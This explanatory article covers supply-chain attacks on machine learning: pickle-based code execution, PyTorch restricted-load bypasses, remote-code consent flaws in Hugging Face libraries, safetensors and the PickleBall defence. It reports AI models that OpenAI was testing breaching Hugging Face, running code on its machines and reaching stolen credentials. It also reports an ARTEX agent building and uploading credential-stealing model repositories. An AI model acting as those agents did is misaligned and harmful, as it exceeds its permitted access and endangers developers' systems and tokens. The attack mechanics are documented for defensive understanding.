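# Supply-chain attacks on machine learning through shared models, libraries and platform tokens

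## What does an AI project take from outside, and where can an attacker enter?

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a file or program that the target will download anyway, rather than breaking into the target's computers directly. In ordinary software, this is usually a library, a body of ready-made code that other programs build on. Machine learning gives attackers other things to tamper with, because few developers train a large model from scratch. Most start from a pretrained model that somebody else published and run it with code that somebody else wrote.

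The two most important public sources for an AI project are model hubs and package indexes. A model hub is a website where people publish and download models and datasets. The best known is Hugging Face. A package index stores libraries, which an installer program downloads. For Python, the language of most AI work, the index is the Python Package Index (PyPI), run by the non-profit Python Software Foundation.

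In November 2026, the security researcher Düzgün scanned every public model on Hugging Face and counted 3,273,389 (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the site also holds over 1 million datasets and 2 million Spaces, which are applications that run on Hugging Face's own machines. In September, Jensen Huang reported more than 18 million users but gave lower figures for datasets (at least 500,000) and applications (at least 1 million), perhaps from an older count (*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and a little over 2 million public models at the end of 2025.

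By its own count, PyPI had 941,507 projects and about 10.2 million releases in late November 2026. According to PyPI (2025), the index answered an average of 81,000 requests a second during 2025, and publishers added more than 3.9 million files, or over 10,000 a day. No staff could read that many files before they become public.

The chipmaker Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. As of 4 December, the sale still needed regulators' clearance, and Nvidia was aiming to close it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026), which cites Reuters. The department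 is concerned about competition, but Hugging Face's role in distributing AI is also why attackers care about it.

### One project, step by step

Suppose a developer at a small company wants a model that sorts customer complaints by topic. They would typically install some libraries, download a pretrained language model and a public dataset of complaints, fine-tune the model (continue its training on the new examples) on a rented machine, and upload the result to the company's Hugging Face account.

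The developer first installs perhaps five libraries by name. The installer also fetches their dependencies, which are other libraries they need, and then the dependencies of those. The machine ends up with dozens of packages, most of which the developer has never heard of. Each package's maintainers can publish a new version at any time, and so can anyone who gains access to a maintainer's account. Many maintainers leave publishing to a build pipeline, an automated system that tests, builds and publishes the software whenever its source code changes, so whoever controls the pipeline can publish as well.

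PyPI checks uploads mostly for form. According to its blog, it rejects badly built archives, version names longer than 128 characters, and accounts with disposable email addresses. These rules don't detect harmful code. To find it, PyPI depends largely on outside researchers who scan packages after publication and report what they find. The Python Software Foundation's *Announcing the PSF Security Roadmap for Python and PyPI* (2026) describes an automatic quarantine that takes effect only when several trusted reporters flag the same project. In other cases, one of a small number of administrators has to decide. The automatic quarantine ended an attack through a library called Telnyx in under three hours. At its 2025 average, PyPI answers about 870 million requests in three hours, though only a small fraction are for any one library.

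PyPI also removed 60% more malware than the year before, according to the Python Software Foundation's *Announcing new Security Developer at the PSF* (2026). This figure covers only malware that was caught, so better reporting would raise it just as more attacks would.

A harmful library can do a lot of damage because Python doesn't isolate the libraries in a program from one another. Some packages run code during installation, and all of them run code when a program loads them. That code has all the permissions of the person who started the program. Even a package that draws progress bars can read the developer's files, which usually include tokens. A token is a secret string that lets whoever holds it act as an account, within set permissions. The developer's laptop might hold one token for Hugging Face, another for the company's source code and a key to the company's cloud storage.

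The next thing a developer takes is the model, which is stored on the hub in a model repository. This is one project's folder, and it holds the weights (the numbers the model learned in training, in one or more files), some configuration files and sometimes Python code. According to Hugging Face, repositories have versions, a commit history and branches, much like source code repositories. A commit is one saved state of the folder. Unless the developer asks for a particular commit, the download tool takes the newest one on the main branch. The repository's owner, any colleague with write access, or any stranger with a token that grants it can add a commit at any time.

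Hugging Face scans the files that people upload, including pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and a pickle file can run code when a program opens it. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scanner compares the functions a pickle file calls with a list of safe functions and a list of dangerous ones, and leaves the decision to the user when a function is on neither list. Liu and colleagues doubt that most users know enough to decide, and the developer in this example, who wants to sort complaints, very likely does not.

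A dataset is mostly text, but some datasets come with a loader script, a piece of Python that fetches and arranges the records. In *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026), the security company Rapid7 counts loader scripts, notebooks and even models and datasets among the things that look like research materials but often behave like executable code. A plain table of complaints runs no code, but its owner can still edit the rows and so change what the model learns.

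The work then moves to the rented machine, which starts out blank. A setup script repeats all the installations and downloads there, often with nobody watching, and takes the newest versions available that day, so the files that run may differ from the ones the developer tested on the laptop. The machine also needs a token to upload the finished model and a key to reach the company's own data. Developers commonly pass these secrets to programs as environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts and that every library inside it can read. Cloud machines often also have a metadata service, an internal address from which programs can request credentials for the cloud account. Rapid7 advises security teams to treat unexpected reads of environment variables or the metadata service as a warning sign.

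The last step is the upload. Hugging Face checks that the token is valid and permits writing to this repository, but it cannot tell from the token alone whether the developer or a thief is sending it. After the upload, the company is a supplier, and anyone who builds on its complaint sorter depends on how well the company guards that token.

### Trust by name and trust by content

At nearly every step, the developer asked for something by name, such as a library or a model. Trusting a name means accepting whatever its holder is serving at the moment of the request. The name stays the same when a maintainer sells the project, a thief takes over the account, or an ordinary update brings in a bad dependency, so it does not guarantee which files the developer gets.

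The alternative is to trust a file by its content, using a digest, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file. The common method SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given file's digest; guessing would take about 2^256 attempts. So the developer can record the digest of a file that works, compute it again after each later download, and stop if the two differ. Fixing the exact version, commit or digest in this way is called pinning.

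The check is only as reliable as the source of the digest d. If an installer gets both the file and its digest from the same index, the check will catch a damaged download, but an intruder who controls the index can replace both. A matching digest also shows only that the file hasn't changed, so a file that was already harmful when the developer pinned it will still pass.

A recent breach shows one use of digests. On 23 November 2026 an attacker ran commands on the web servers of Hex.pm, the package index for the programming languages Erlang and Elixir. Afterwards, Nesbitt writes in *This Week in Package Management* (2026), the team compared its package files with their checksums, another word for digests, and found that they matched. It also matched all 23 releases from the hours of the incident to entries in the audit log. These checks were good evidence that users had not received altered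 packages, but they could not show what the attacker had read. Hex.pm does not log reads of its database, so email addresses and scrambled passwords may have leaked.

The Python Software Foundation regularly audits PyPI but says it cannot rule out a compromise. It plans for installers to reject files that someone has modified or hijacked. For now, downloaders can check the security tab that project pages have had since November 2026. According to PyPI (2026), the tab shows where release files come from and warns when that origin has changed or disappeared. This only helps people who check the tab, so it does not protect installs run by a setup script on a rented machine.

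### Three ways in

An attacker can enter the complaint project through a harmful model file, a compromised library or a leaked credential. Each route requires different skills, but using one can give the attacker what they need to use another.

A harmful model file requires the least from the attacker. In Liu and colleagues' scenario, the attacker needs an account on the hub but no access to the victim's system. The code runs when the victim loads the model, whether to use, fine-tune or just evaluate it. The example project loads the model on the rented machine, a few lines of code away from the upload token, so one bad file can leak that token.

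ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which relays research by the security firm JFrog, reports that a new account published a supposed Llama model on 24 November 2026. The repository contained a credential-stealing program instead of model weights. The program ran if the user allowed remote code, meaning Python files from the repository that the loading library downloads and executes. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The case is therefore stronger evidence that attackers try this method than that it has harmed users.

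An attacker with a leaked credential does not need to lure users to an unfamiliar model or package. A token with write access to a popular model repository lets the attacker upload a harmful file under a name that people already trust, and a token for a package index allows the same with a library. Some leaks expose many accounts at once. In 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder might have read the secrets of some of its Spaces.

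A compromised library spreads furthest, because it gets installed as a dependency in projects whose owners never chose it. Attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call many different language models, in 2026. Libraries also run inside build pipelines, and a pipeline that publishes software can usually access the credentials for publishing it. An attacker who steals one maintainer's token can therefore publish a malicious release, use it to steal more tokens, and use those to publish further releases or alter models.

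An attacker who gets through one of these steps cannot always take the next. A read-only token does not let anyone publish, and a token for one repository endangers only that repository. A machine with no secrets on it gives the intruder little beyond computing time and whatever data is there. In the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, the intruders were AI models that OpenAI was testing, and they got through most of the steps. According to Rapid7, they used the processing of a dataset to run code on one of the hub's machines, then reached stolen credentials and other internal systems. Hugging Face said that nobody had tampered with the models, datasets or Spaces on the site. The attack did not spread from the hub to its users, which would have mattered most to the developer with the complaints.

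### Running code or changing the model

An attacker who can alter a model repository or a dataset can also change how the model behaves without compromising the machine it runs on. Someone could adjust the weights, or add a few hundred rows to the training data, so that a model that sorts customer feedback files every complaint about one product under "praise". No foreign program runs and no token leaves the machine. A format that keeps code out of the weights file doesn't prevent this, because the harmful change is in the weights themselves, and a scanner that looks for suspicious instructions has nothing to find. The defender has to test what the model does, which is in many ways harder than scanning a file.

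The main subject here is attacks that run code on a machine, and the theft and tampering that follow. Some of these attacks also alter a model's behaviour to get the code to run. In the main campaign that Düzgün found, the attacker hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of a model file, where it did nothing by itself. A later change to the repository made the model include in its answers the command that would unpack the program. A person, or a software agent acting for one, still had to run that command.

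## How can opening a model file run an attacker's code?

A model saved as a pickle file can do harm as soon as a program opens it, because opening a pickle runs the instructions inside. Some of those instructions can call functions that the file's author chose.

### A pickle file is a list of instructions

A pickle file holds the steps for rebuilding a saved object, which can be anything from a single number to a whole trained model. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PICKLEBALL* that a small interpreter inside Python, the Pickle Machine, carries out these steps one at a time. It keeps its working values on a stack, a pile where each step adds or removes values at the top.

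Take a harmless file that prints the word "hello" when somebody opens it. It needs six instructions:

| Instruction | What the Pickle Machine does | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL "builtins print" | finds Python's built-in function `print` by its name and puts it on the stack | `print` |
| MARK | puts down a marker where a group of values begins | `print`, marker |
| UNICODE "hello" | adds the text "hello" | `print`, marker, "hello" |
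| TUPLE | packs everything above the marker into one group of arguments | `print`, ("hello") |
| REDUCE | takes off the arguments and the function, calls the function with them, and puts the result on the stack | `None` |
| STOP | hands the top value to the program that opened the file | empty |

The word appears on the screen at the fifth step, but the program that opened the file doesn't get its object until the sixth. Here the object is `None`, Python's value for "nothing", which is what `print` returns. Checking the object after loading can't prevent the call, and neither can an error later in the file, because the call has already happened.

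The file contains the name of a function that Python already has and a word to pass to it, but no program code of its own. That is enough for an attack, because Python comes with functions that hand a piece of text to the operating system as a command. The instructions for an ordinary model can follow the call, so the user gets a working model and no sign that anything else ran.

Pickle has an instruction for calling functions because some objects need it. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a tensor (an array of numbers, such as a model's weights) whose numbers are stored in a separate file. The programmer adds a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function for reading that file and the file's name. Pickle saves both, and on loading it calls the function with the name. It never checks whether the function is related to the object. According to Kellas and colleagues, people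 have warned publicly about this since 2011.

### What torch.load does

Pickle became a model format mostly through PyTorch, the main library for developing models. Its function `torch.save` writes an object to a file, and `torch.load` reads it back. Both use pickle by default, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. This was convenient because Python already included pickle, and the same function could save one tensor, a list of tensors or a complete model with its training settings.

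Since version 1.6, PyTorch has saved files as ZIP archives. Each archive has a folder called `data`, which holds the raw numbers, and a small file called `data.pkl`, which holds the pickle instructions for assembling them. Without restrictions, `torch.load` runs these instructions and fetches the numbers as needed. Nearly all the bytes of a large model are numbers, but an attacker only has to change `data.pkl`.

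PyTorch recommends saving a model's "state dict", a table that pairs the name of each part of the model with its tensor. To load the model, the developer builds an empty one from source code and fills in the saved numbers. Saving the whole model object instead is less work for the developer but makes the file depend on many more classes and functions. A state dict needs very few, so a loader can block all others.

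PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, warns that models are programs and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. For years, though, `torch.load` by default relied on users to know this.

### The restricted loading mode

In 2022, PyTorch 1.13 added a `weights_only` option to `torch.load`. It replaces Python's Pickle Machine with a stricter one that lets a file use only the classes and functions on an allowlist. The original list, described in PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, covered simple values such as numbers and text, the usual lists and tables, and PyTorch's own types for tensors and their storage. The stricter machine also never imports anything new while it reads a file. The "hello" file would fail at its first instruction because `print` isn't on the list.

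The option was off by default, so it protected only people who knew to turn it on. PyTorch 2.4 began warning users that the default would change, and version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025, turned the option on by default (PyTorch, 2025). In *BC-Breaking Change*, the developer mikaylagawarecki announced the switch and cited a recent insider attack at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. An intern there had disrupted the training of large models, partly by putting code into checkpoints, the files in which a training run saves its progress.

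Under the new default, a plain state dict still loads, but a file that holds a whole model object fails. The error message lists two workarounds, both meant for files from a trusted source. The user can add the missing functions to the allowlist, or set `weights_only` to false, which according to the message "will likely succeed" but can let the file run arbitrary code. A developer who just wants the model to load, like the one with the customer complaints, may well choose the second.

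Sometimes a library's maintainers switch off the restricted mode for their users. Kellas and colleagues describe flair, a text-analysis library whose models use functions outside PyTorch's list. Its maintainers disabled the mode inside their own loading function, so anyone who follows the instructions for a popular flair model loads it without protection. An environment variable, `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, can override such choices throughout a program, but the flair model then fails to load.

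Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular repositories on Hugging Face that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function or class that the restricted mode forbids. Users downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. The researchers counted only 36 different forbidden functions and classes, many of them from well-known libraries such as NumPy, so a somewhat longer list of permitted ones would let many of these models load.

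### Two flaws in the restricted mode

The security researcher Ji'an Zhou found that a file could run code even in the restricted mode, `weights_only=True`. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32434 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in an open database of such flaws, it affected every PyTorch version up to 2.5.1, was fixed in version 2.6.0, and has a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

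The weakness involved TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model with its own program so that it can run without the original Python code. When `torch.load` recognised a TorchScript archive, it passed the file to a separate loader that the allowlist didn't cover. The allowlist itself worked as intended, but an attacker could avoid it by using a TorchScript file. *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (2025), a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, was about the dangers of this part of PyTorch.

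The advisory appeared on 18 April 2025, 79 days after version 2.6 came out. Anyone who had already upgraded had both the fix and the safer default. Users of older versions were still exposed, including those who had turned the option on because PyTorch's documentation called it safe.

Zhou found a second flaw in the restricted mode, and it became public in January 2026. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes two missing checks. The loader let a file apply an instruction meant for tables to other kinds of object, and it didn't check that a tensor's declared size matched the data in the archive. Either could corrupt the program's memory, which can sometimes let an attacker run code. Debian, an operating system that includes PyTorch, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-24747 and reported it against its package of version 2.6.0. Version 2.10.0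 fixed the flaw, so upgrading to 2.6 is no longer enough.

PyTorch's documentation now says that the restricted mode leaves fewer ways to attack, but that memory corruption may still be possible. That seems fair, because the mode blocks the ordinary attack, in which a file names a dangerous function, but still runs instructions that a stranger wrote. A mistake in how it handles any permitted instruction can create a new vulnerability.

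### Keras files

Formats other than pickle have the same problem. Keras, another library for building models, lets developers add a small function of their own to a model as a "Lambda layer", and the saved file contains that function's code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites a 2024 advisory on these layers, CVE-2024-3660, as a sign that any format that mixes data with executable logic has this weakness. Keras has a safe mode that refuses such layers, but *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes ways around it. In one, CVE-2025-9906, a crafted file could switch off safe mode while it loaded. Older Keras files in the HDF5 format also escaped some of the newer checks.

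### Safetensors: a file with nothing to call

Hugging Face released the safetensors file format in September 2022 to store weights without any instructions to run. The first 8 bytes of a safetensors file hold a number N, the length of the header. The next N bytes are the header, written in JSON, a common text format for data. It lists each tensor's name, number type and shape, and where its bytes begin and end. The rest of the file is the tensors' raw bytes.

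A Safetensors loader has little to read, as a small example file in its source code (*tensor.rs*) shows. The example file contains one tensor named "test", a 2-by-2 grid of 32-bit integers. Its first 8 bytes give the length of the header, which is 60 characters long and places the tensor at bytes 0 to 16 of the data section. With the 16 bytes of data, the whole file is 84 bytes.

Before it hands over any numbers, the loader checks that:

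- the header is no longer than 100 million bytes and fits inside the file;
- the header is valid text and valid JSON, with the expected fields;
- the first tensor starts at byte 0 of the data, and each later one starts exactly where the previous one ends;
- each tensor's shape multiplied by the size of its number type equals the space set aside for it (here 2 × 2 × 32 bits = 128 bits, or 16 bytes);
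- these multiplications don't overflow, meaning that they don't produce a number too large for the computer to store correctly;
- the last tensor ends exactly at the end of the file.

If any check fails, the loader stops with an error. The format's description also requires the header to begin with a curly bracket. The loader doesn't check this directly, but the JSON reader rejects any header that isn't a well-formed table.

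Opening such a file runs only the loader's own code, which does the same things for every file. The format has no way to name a function for the loader to call. Every name in the header is only a label, so if an attacker wrote "print" there, the result would be a tensor called "print". The header can also carry free-form notes, which the loader keeps as text.

This also makes a file easy to inspect remotely. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows how to fetch the first 8 bytes of a model on the hub, then the header, and list every tensor without downloading the weights. Python can also list a pickle's instructions without running them, but the reader has to judge whether each function they call is harmless.

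The remaining danger is mistakes in the loader. Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI therefore hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the library. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten problems found in a week's work by two consultants in March 2023, three of medium severity and none of high. It rates the library's memory safety as strong, but its arithmetic and its checking of untrusted data as weak.

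The most notable problem was that an attacker could append data to a valid file. One file could then be both a safetensors model and a model in another format, and two programs could load different models from it. As a demonstration, the auditors made their report both a PDF and a ZIP archive containing four such files. The fix is a rule that the last tensor must end at the end of the file.

Another finding was that the script for converting PyTorch files to safetensors loaded them with unrestricted pickle, so a malicious model could attack the machine running the conversion. Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation, but these don't remove the danger. The safest course is to convert unknown files on an isolated machine that holds no tokens.

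By late April 2023, the auditors considered nine of the ten problems resolved. The remaining one, which they had marked as informational, was that the loader accepts empty tensors. Hugging Face tried to forbid them but reversed the change because PyTorch itself produces them.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports no critical flaw that would let a file run code, but adds that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. The audit took only two person-weeks, and the code has changed since. The format's simplicity is a stronger argument for safetensors, since a loader that only reads a table and copies numbers can fail in far fewer ways than one that follows instructions in the file. However, the format protects only the weights file, and a model repository can also contain Python code and chat templates.

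### How many models still use pickle

The newest count, *DITTO* (2026), examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found 9,544 pickle models in 929 of them (9.3%), an average of about ten each.

Kellas and colleagues had arrived at a much higher figure. In March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle. Most of the difference probably comes from what the two studies counted. *DITTO* looked only at new repositories, while Kellas and colleagues included old ones that people still use. They also identified formats by file extension, and *DITTO* found that about 6% of the files with suspicious extensions weren't confirmed pickles. Together, the figures suggest that new publishers mostly avoid pickle, while many older pickle files remain in use. This fits Hugging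 Face's report in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) that safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on the hub.

Monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files grew from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025, according to figures cited in *PickleFuzzer* (2026). That total overstates the exposure, because about 1.7 billion of the downloads were of repositories that also offered safetensors, which Hugging Face's transformers library uses by default when both are available. The risk is clearer for repositories that offered only pickle, which had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

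People keep using pickle partly out of habit, since `torch.save` produces it. Converting to a safer format can also fail or cause compatibility problems with other software, and publishers who do convert often keep the pickle file for users with older programs. Publishers sometimes also add pickle files to models that began in a safe format. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 with an added pickle file containing the training settings.

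Speed gives some developers another reason to use pickle. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) timed pickle and safetensors on 11 models. Pickle wrote checkpoints of about 1 GiB or more 1.26 to 1.51 times faster, which saved up to 7.84 seconds on an 18 GiB file. Safetensors read every model 1.24 to 1.87 times faster. A team that saves checkpoints many times a day during training may prefer pickle, but a publisher writes a finished model once and other people read it many times, so safetensors is the faster choice on a hub.

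Hugging Face says it is working with the PyTorch team to let PyTorch itself save models in the safetensors format. This could end the practice of saving new models as pickle files, but it would not change the files already on the hub.

### PickleBall: a separate policy for each library

For those older files, Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a loader that replaces Python's pickle module. PyTorch's restricted mode has one default list of allowed functions and classes for all models, so it rejects flair models. PickleBall works out a separate list for each library, assuming that a flair model should need only what flair's own code uses to rebuild it.

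PickleBall makes this list before anyone opens the model. The user names the library and the class of model they expect, and PickleBall reads the library's source code without running it. It starts with the definition of that class, adds the types of all its parts, then the types of their parts, and so on until it finds no new types. If a class has its own `__reduce__` method, PickleBall also adds the function that the method returns.

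The resulting policy has two lists, one of everything a file may refer to and a much shorter one of the functions it may call. For sentence_transformers, a library for comparing texts, the policy lets a file refer to 1,087 items but call only 61. The models the researchers examined referred to 5 and called 2, so even a tailored policy allows much more than a typical file needs.

Reading source code doesn't reveal everything, because Python programs can attach new parts to an object while they run. So when a file refers to something outside the policy, PickleBall substitutes an empty placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use that placeholder. This allows many flair models to load even though they contain leftover training records that aren't needed to run them.

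Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Earlier researchers had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the team built the other two to get past scanners. PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and correctly loaded 201 of the harmless ones (79.8%). PyTorch's restricted mode also blocked all 84 but loaded only 157 of the harmless ones (62.3%). Separate policies therefore let users load more harmless models, with no measured difference in security.

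The gain varied by library. PyTorch's mode loaded none of the 18 flair models, while PickleBall loaded 17. But PickleBall loaded only 19 of the 63 models from two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, partly because their files refer to the same code under inconsistent names. It loaded 182 of the other 189 models, about 96%. The overall share therefore depends heavily on which libraries are in the sample. The researchers chose these libraries because they define their own model classes, so the share is not an estimate for the whole hub.

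PickleBall got a perfect score against malicious files, but none of those files was designed to defeat it, and all of them relied on functions that no sensible policy would allow. An attacker who knew the policy could try to combine permitted functions into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall or on PyTorch's restricted mode, but they leave open whether one is possible.

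PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to make a policy for each library, and enforcing the policy added a median of 1.75% to loading time. Preparing the libraries took more work, since the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 by hand before their tool could analyse them. They suggest that library maintainers generate a policy with each release and ship it with the library, which would spare users the work. Users would then be trusting the maintainers for the policy as well as the code, so PickleBall offers no protection if an attacker has compromised the library itself.

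## If the weights are in a safe format, what else in a model repository can do harm?

To run a model, a program needs the weights, code that combines them in the right order and, for a language model, rules for turning a conversation into text the model can read. A model repository can supply the code and the rules, and an attacker can tamper with either without changing the weights.

### Remote code

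Hugging Face's transformers library, a common tool for loading language models, contains code for well-known model designs. If the developer with the customer complaints picks a standard Llama model, the library can already build it. A research group that doesn't want to wait for the library to support its new design can put its own Python files in the model repository.

The repository's settings file, `config.json`, can have an entry called `auto_map`, which pairs a general name that the library uses with a class in one of the repository's files. For example, with the pair `"AutoModel": "modeling_new.NewModel"`, the library builds the model from the class `NewModel` in `modeling_new.py`.

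The library doesn't run such files unless the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. It then downloads the files and runs them before it reads any weights. The setting doesn't limit what the code can do, so code that steals passwords needs only the same consent as a harmless model design.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, works in much the same way. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reproduces the error message that appears when a repository needs custom code. It says the code "must be executed to correctly load the model", links to the file and asks for consent. This is fair warning for users with the skill and time to read the code, but others mainly learn that the model won't work until they agree.

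### Malicious models from an AI agent

The campaign that JFrog reported in *The Agent That Robbed Itself* on 24 November 2026 relied on this consent. According to ThreatRoundup, JFrog has high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX built, uploaded and tested the malicious repositories. ARTEX is a tool for attacking computer systems, and in this case it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person who directed it. Earlier that month, the security firm Check Point had described criminals using ARTEX agents to steal credentials, according to Ofonagoro (2026) in *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates*.

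The first fake model, "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", had three ways of running its code. Its `auto_map` entry pointed to the attacker's Python files, two pickle files contained the same program, and its chat template was written to break out of the software that processes templates. PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickle files by default. Transformers blocks the template attack by processing templates in a sandbox, which keeps them away from the rest of the machine, but some model servers don't use one. The attacker therefore depended on remote code, the Python files in the repository, to reach a user with up-to-date libraries.

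Once running, the program collected environment variables and any access token for Kubernetes, a system that manages applications across many machines. It uploaded them to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face, using a write token included in the code. A company that blocks unfamiliar internet addresses would probably have allowed the upload, because its machines need to reach Hugging Face to download models. ThreatRoundup suggests letting these machines download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

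The program first stole data from the agent's own machine. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model there and, in doing so, posted its own OpenAI key, database password and task list to Hugging Face. The task list showed that the agent was also running a phishing server.

Five hours later, the same account published "mistral-7b-utterance", which had no weights at all. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. A pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and the attack didn't need weights because remote code runs before the library looks for them. Anyone who tried the model would soon have noticed that it didn't work, but by then the program would have run. The program searched for folders and settings that seem to belong to one model-serving platform, so the attacker may have had a specific target.

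### Flaws that let code run without consent

Users who leave `trust_remote_code` off expect no code from the repository to run. In 2026, researchers disclosed several flaws in Hugging Face's libraries that let such code run anyway.

Transformers was the most widely used of the affected libraries. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw in it, CVE-2026-4372. The company announced the flaw on 4 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). The library can fetch kernels, which are pieces of fast code for graphics chips, from separate repositories. A model's settings file could name an attacker's kernel repository, and the library would download and run the code without prompting the user. The library's developers had protected the public setting that selects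 a kernel but overlooked an internal one with the same effect.

According to Pluto Security, the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines that also had the optional `kernels` package. The official record in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) covers all versions before 5.3.0. Pluto Security traces the faulty code to a change that first shipped in 4.56.0, so its range is probably more accurate. Version 5.3.0 stops settings files from changing the internal setting and requires the user's consent for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection.

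Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the 187 days before the fix. That number greatly overstates the exposure, because the `kernels` package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, less than 1% as many. Pluto Security replies that the package is common on the machines most worth attacking, such as company servers with graphics chips. That may well be true, but it makes the flaw more serious for those companies without making it more widespread.

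Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, ten days after Pluto Security first reported the problem. The public vulnerability record didn't appear until 24 May, 81 days later. Until then, the only public notice was a line in the release notes that mentioned a security problem with kernels but not its severity. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

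A second flaw in transformers, CVE-2026-5241, became public on 3 June. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45946* (2026) reports that it affected version 5.2.0 when a user loaded a LightGlue model, which matches points between two images. The library read the answer to the consent question from the model's own settings file, so a repository could override a user's refusal.

The three diffusers flaws, which Zaban and Shani described in July, had the same cause. Diffusers checked for custom code while downloading a repository but loaded the code in a later step. The check therefore missed anything that appeared only in the later step.

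| Flaw | Severity (out of 10) | What the check missed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | a file whose name only the later step recognised as custom code | the user loaded the repository in the normal way |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | a change to the repository between the check and the main download | the user had not pinned a commit and did not already have the files |
| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | code from a second repository or from a folder on the user's own disk | the user named the second repository as a source of code, or loaded a local copy that contained custom code |

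Version 0.38.0 fixed all three flaws by moving the check to the point where the code loads. Zaban and Shani date its release to 30 April 2026, but *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) gives 1 May. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* lists every version before 0.38.0 as affected by that flaw, and Debian's *CVE-2026-44827* names version 0.37.0 for the first flaw in the table.

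CVE-2026-45804 was the hardest to exploit, because the gap between the check and the download lasted only about 0.3 seconds. An attacker could not target a particular person, but could change a popular repository repeatedly and hope to catch someone. If a repository had 100,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly, an average of 100,000 × 0.3 / 86,400, or about 0.35, would be in the gap at any moment, so the attacker would catch about one user for every three changes. The attacker would need write access to the repository, and a user who had pinned a commit would be safe.

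Zaban and Shani found a related weakness in transformers that affects users who have agreed to run a repository's code. The library sometimes reads the settings from one commit and then fetches the Python files from a newer one, so a user may run code that differs from what they read and approved. The library prints a warning but runs the new code anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem. Pinning the commit of the code files prevents this switch too.

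CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports a smaller flaw, in which versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a repository's Python file before asking for consent. The library doesn't run the file at that point, but the file stays on the disk even if the user refuses, and a later load that the user does trust might use it. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, knew of no patch on 1 September 2026 and advised users to check or clear the folder where the library stores such files.

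Pluto Security compares the flaw it found to the TorchScript flaw in PyTorch's restricted mode, because in both cases the safe setting left another route of attack open. It therefore advises treating every model load as if it ran a stranger's code, whatever the settings, and keeping passwords and tokens off the machine that loads the model. Neither Pluto Security nor Zaban and Shani report a real attack that used the flaws they found, but the number of separate bypasses found within a few months is a good reason to follow the advice.

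### What a chat template can add to a conversation

A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text. Special markers show where the system instructions, written by whoever runs the application, end and where the user's message begins. Each family of models is trained with different markers, so a model usually comes with a chat template, a small program that inserts the right ones. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a language for filling in text. The inference engine, the program that runs the model, applies the template before each reply.

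A GGUF file contains both the template and the weights. In other repositories, the template comes with the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads.

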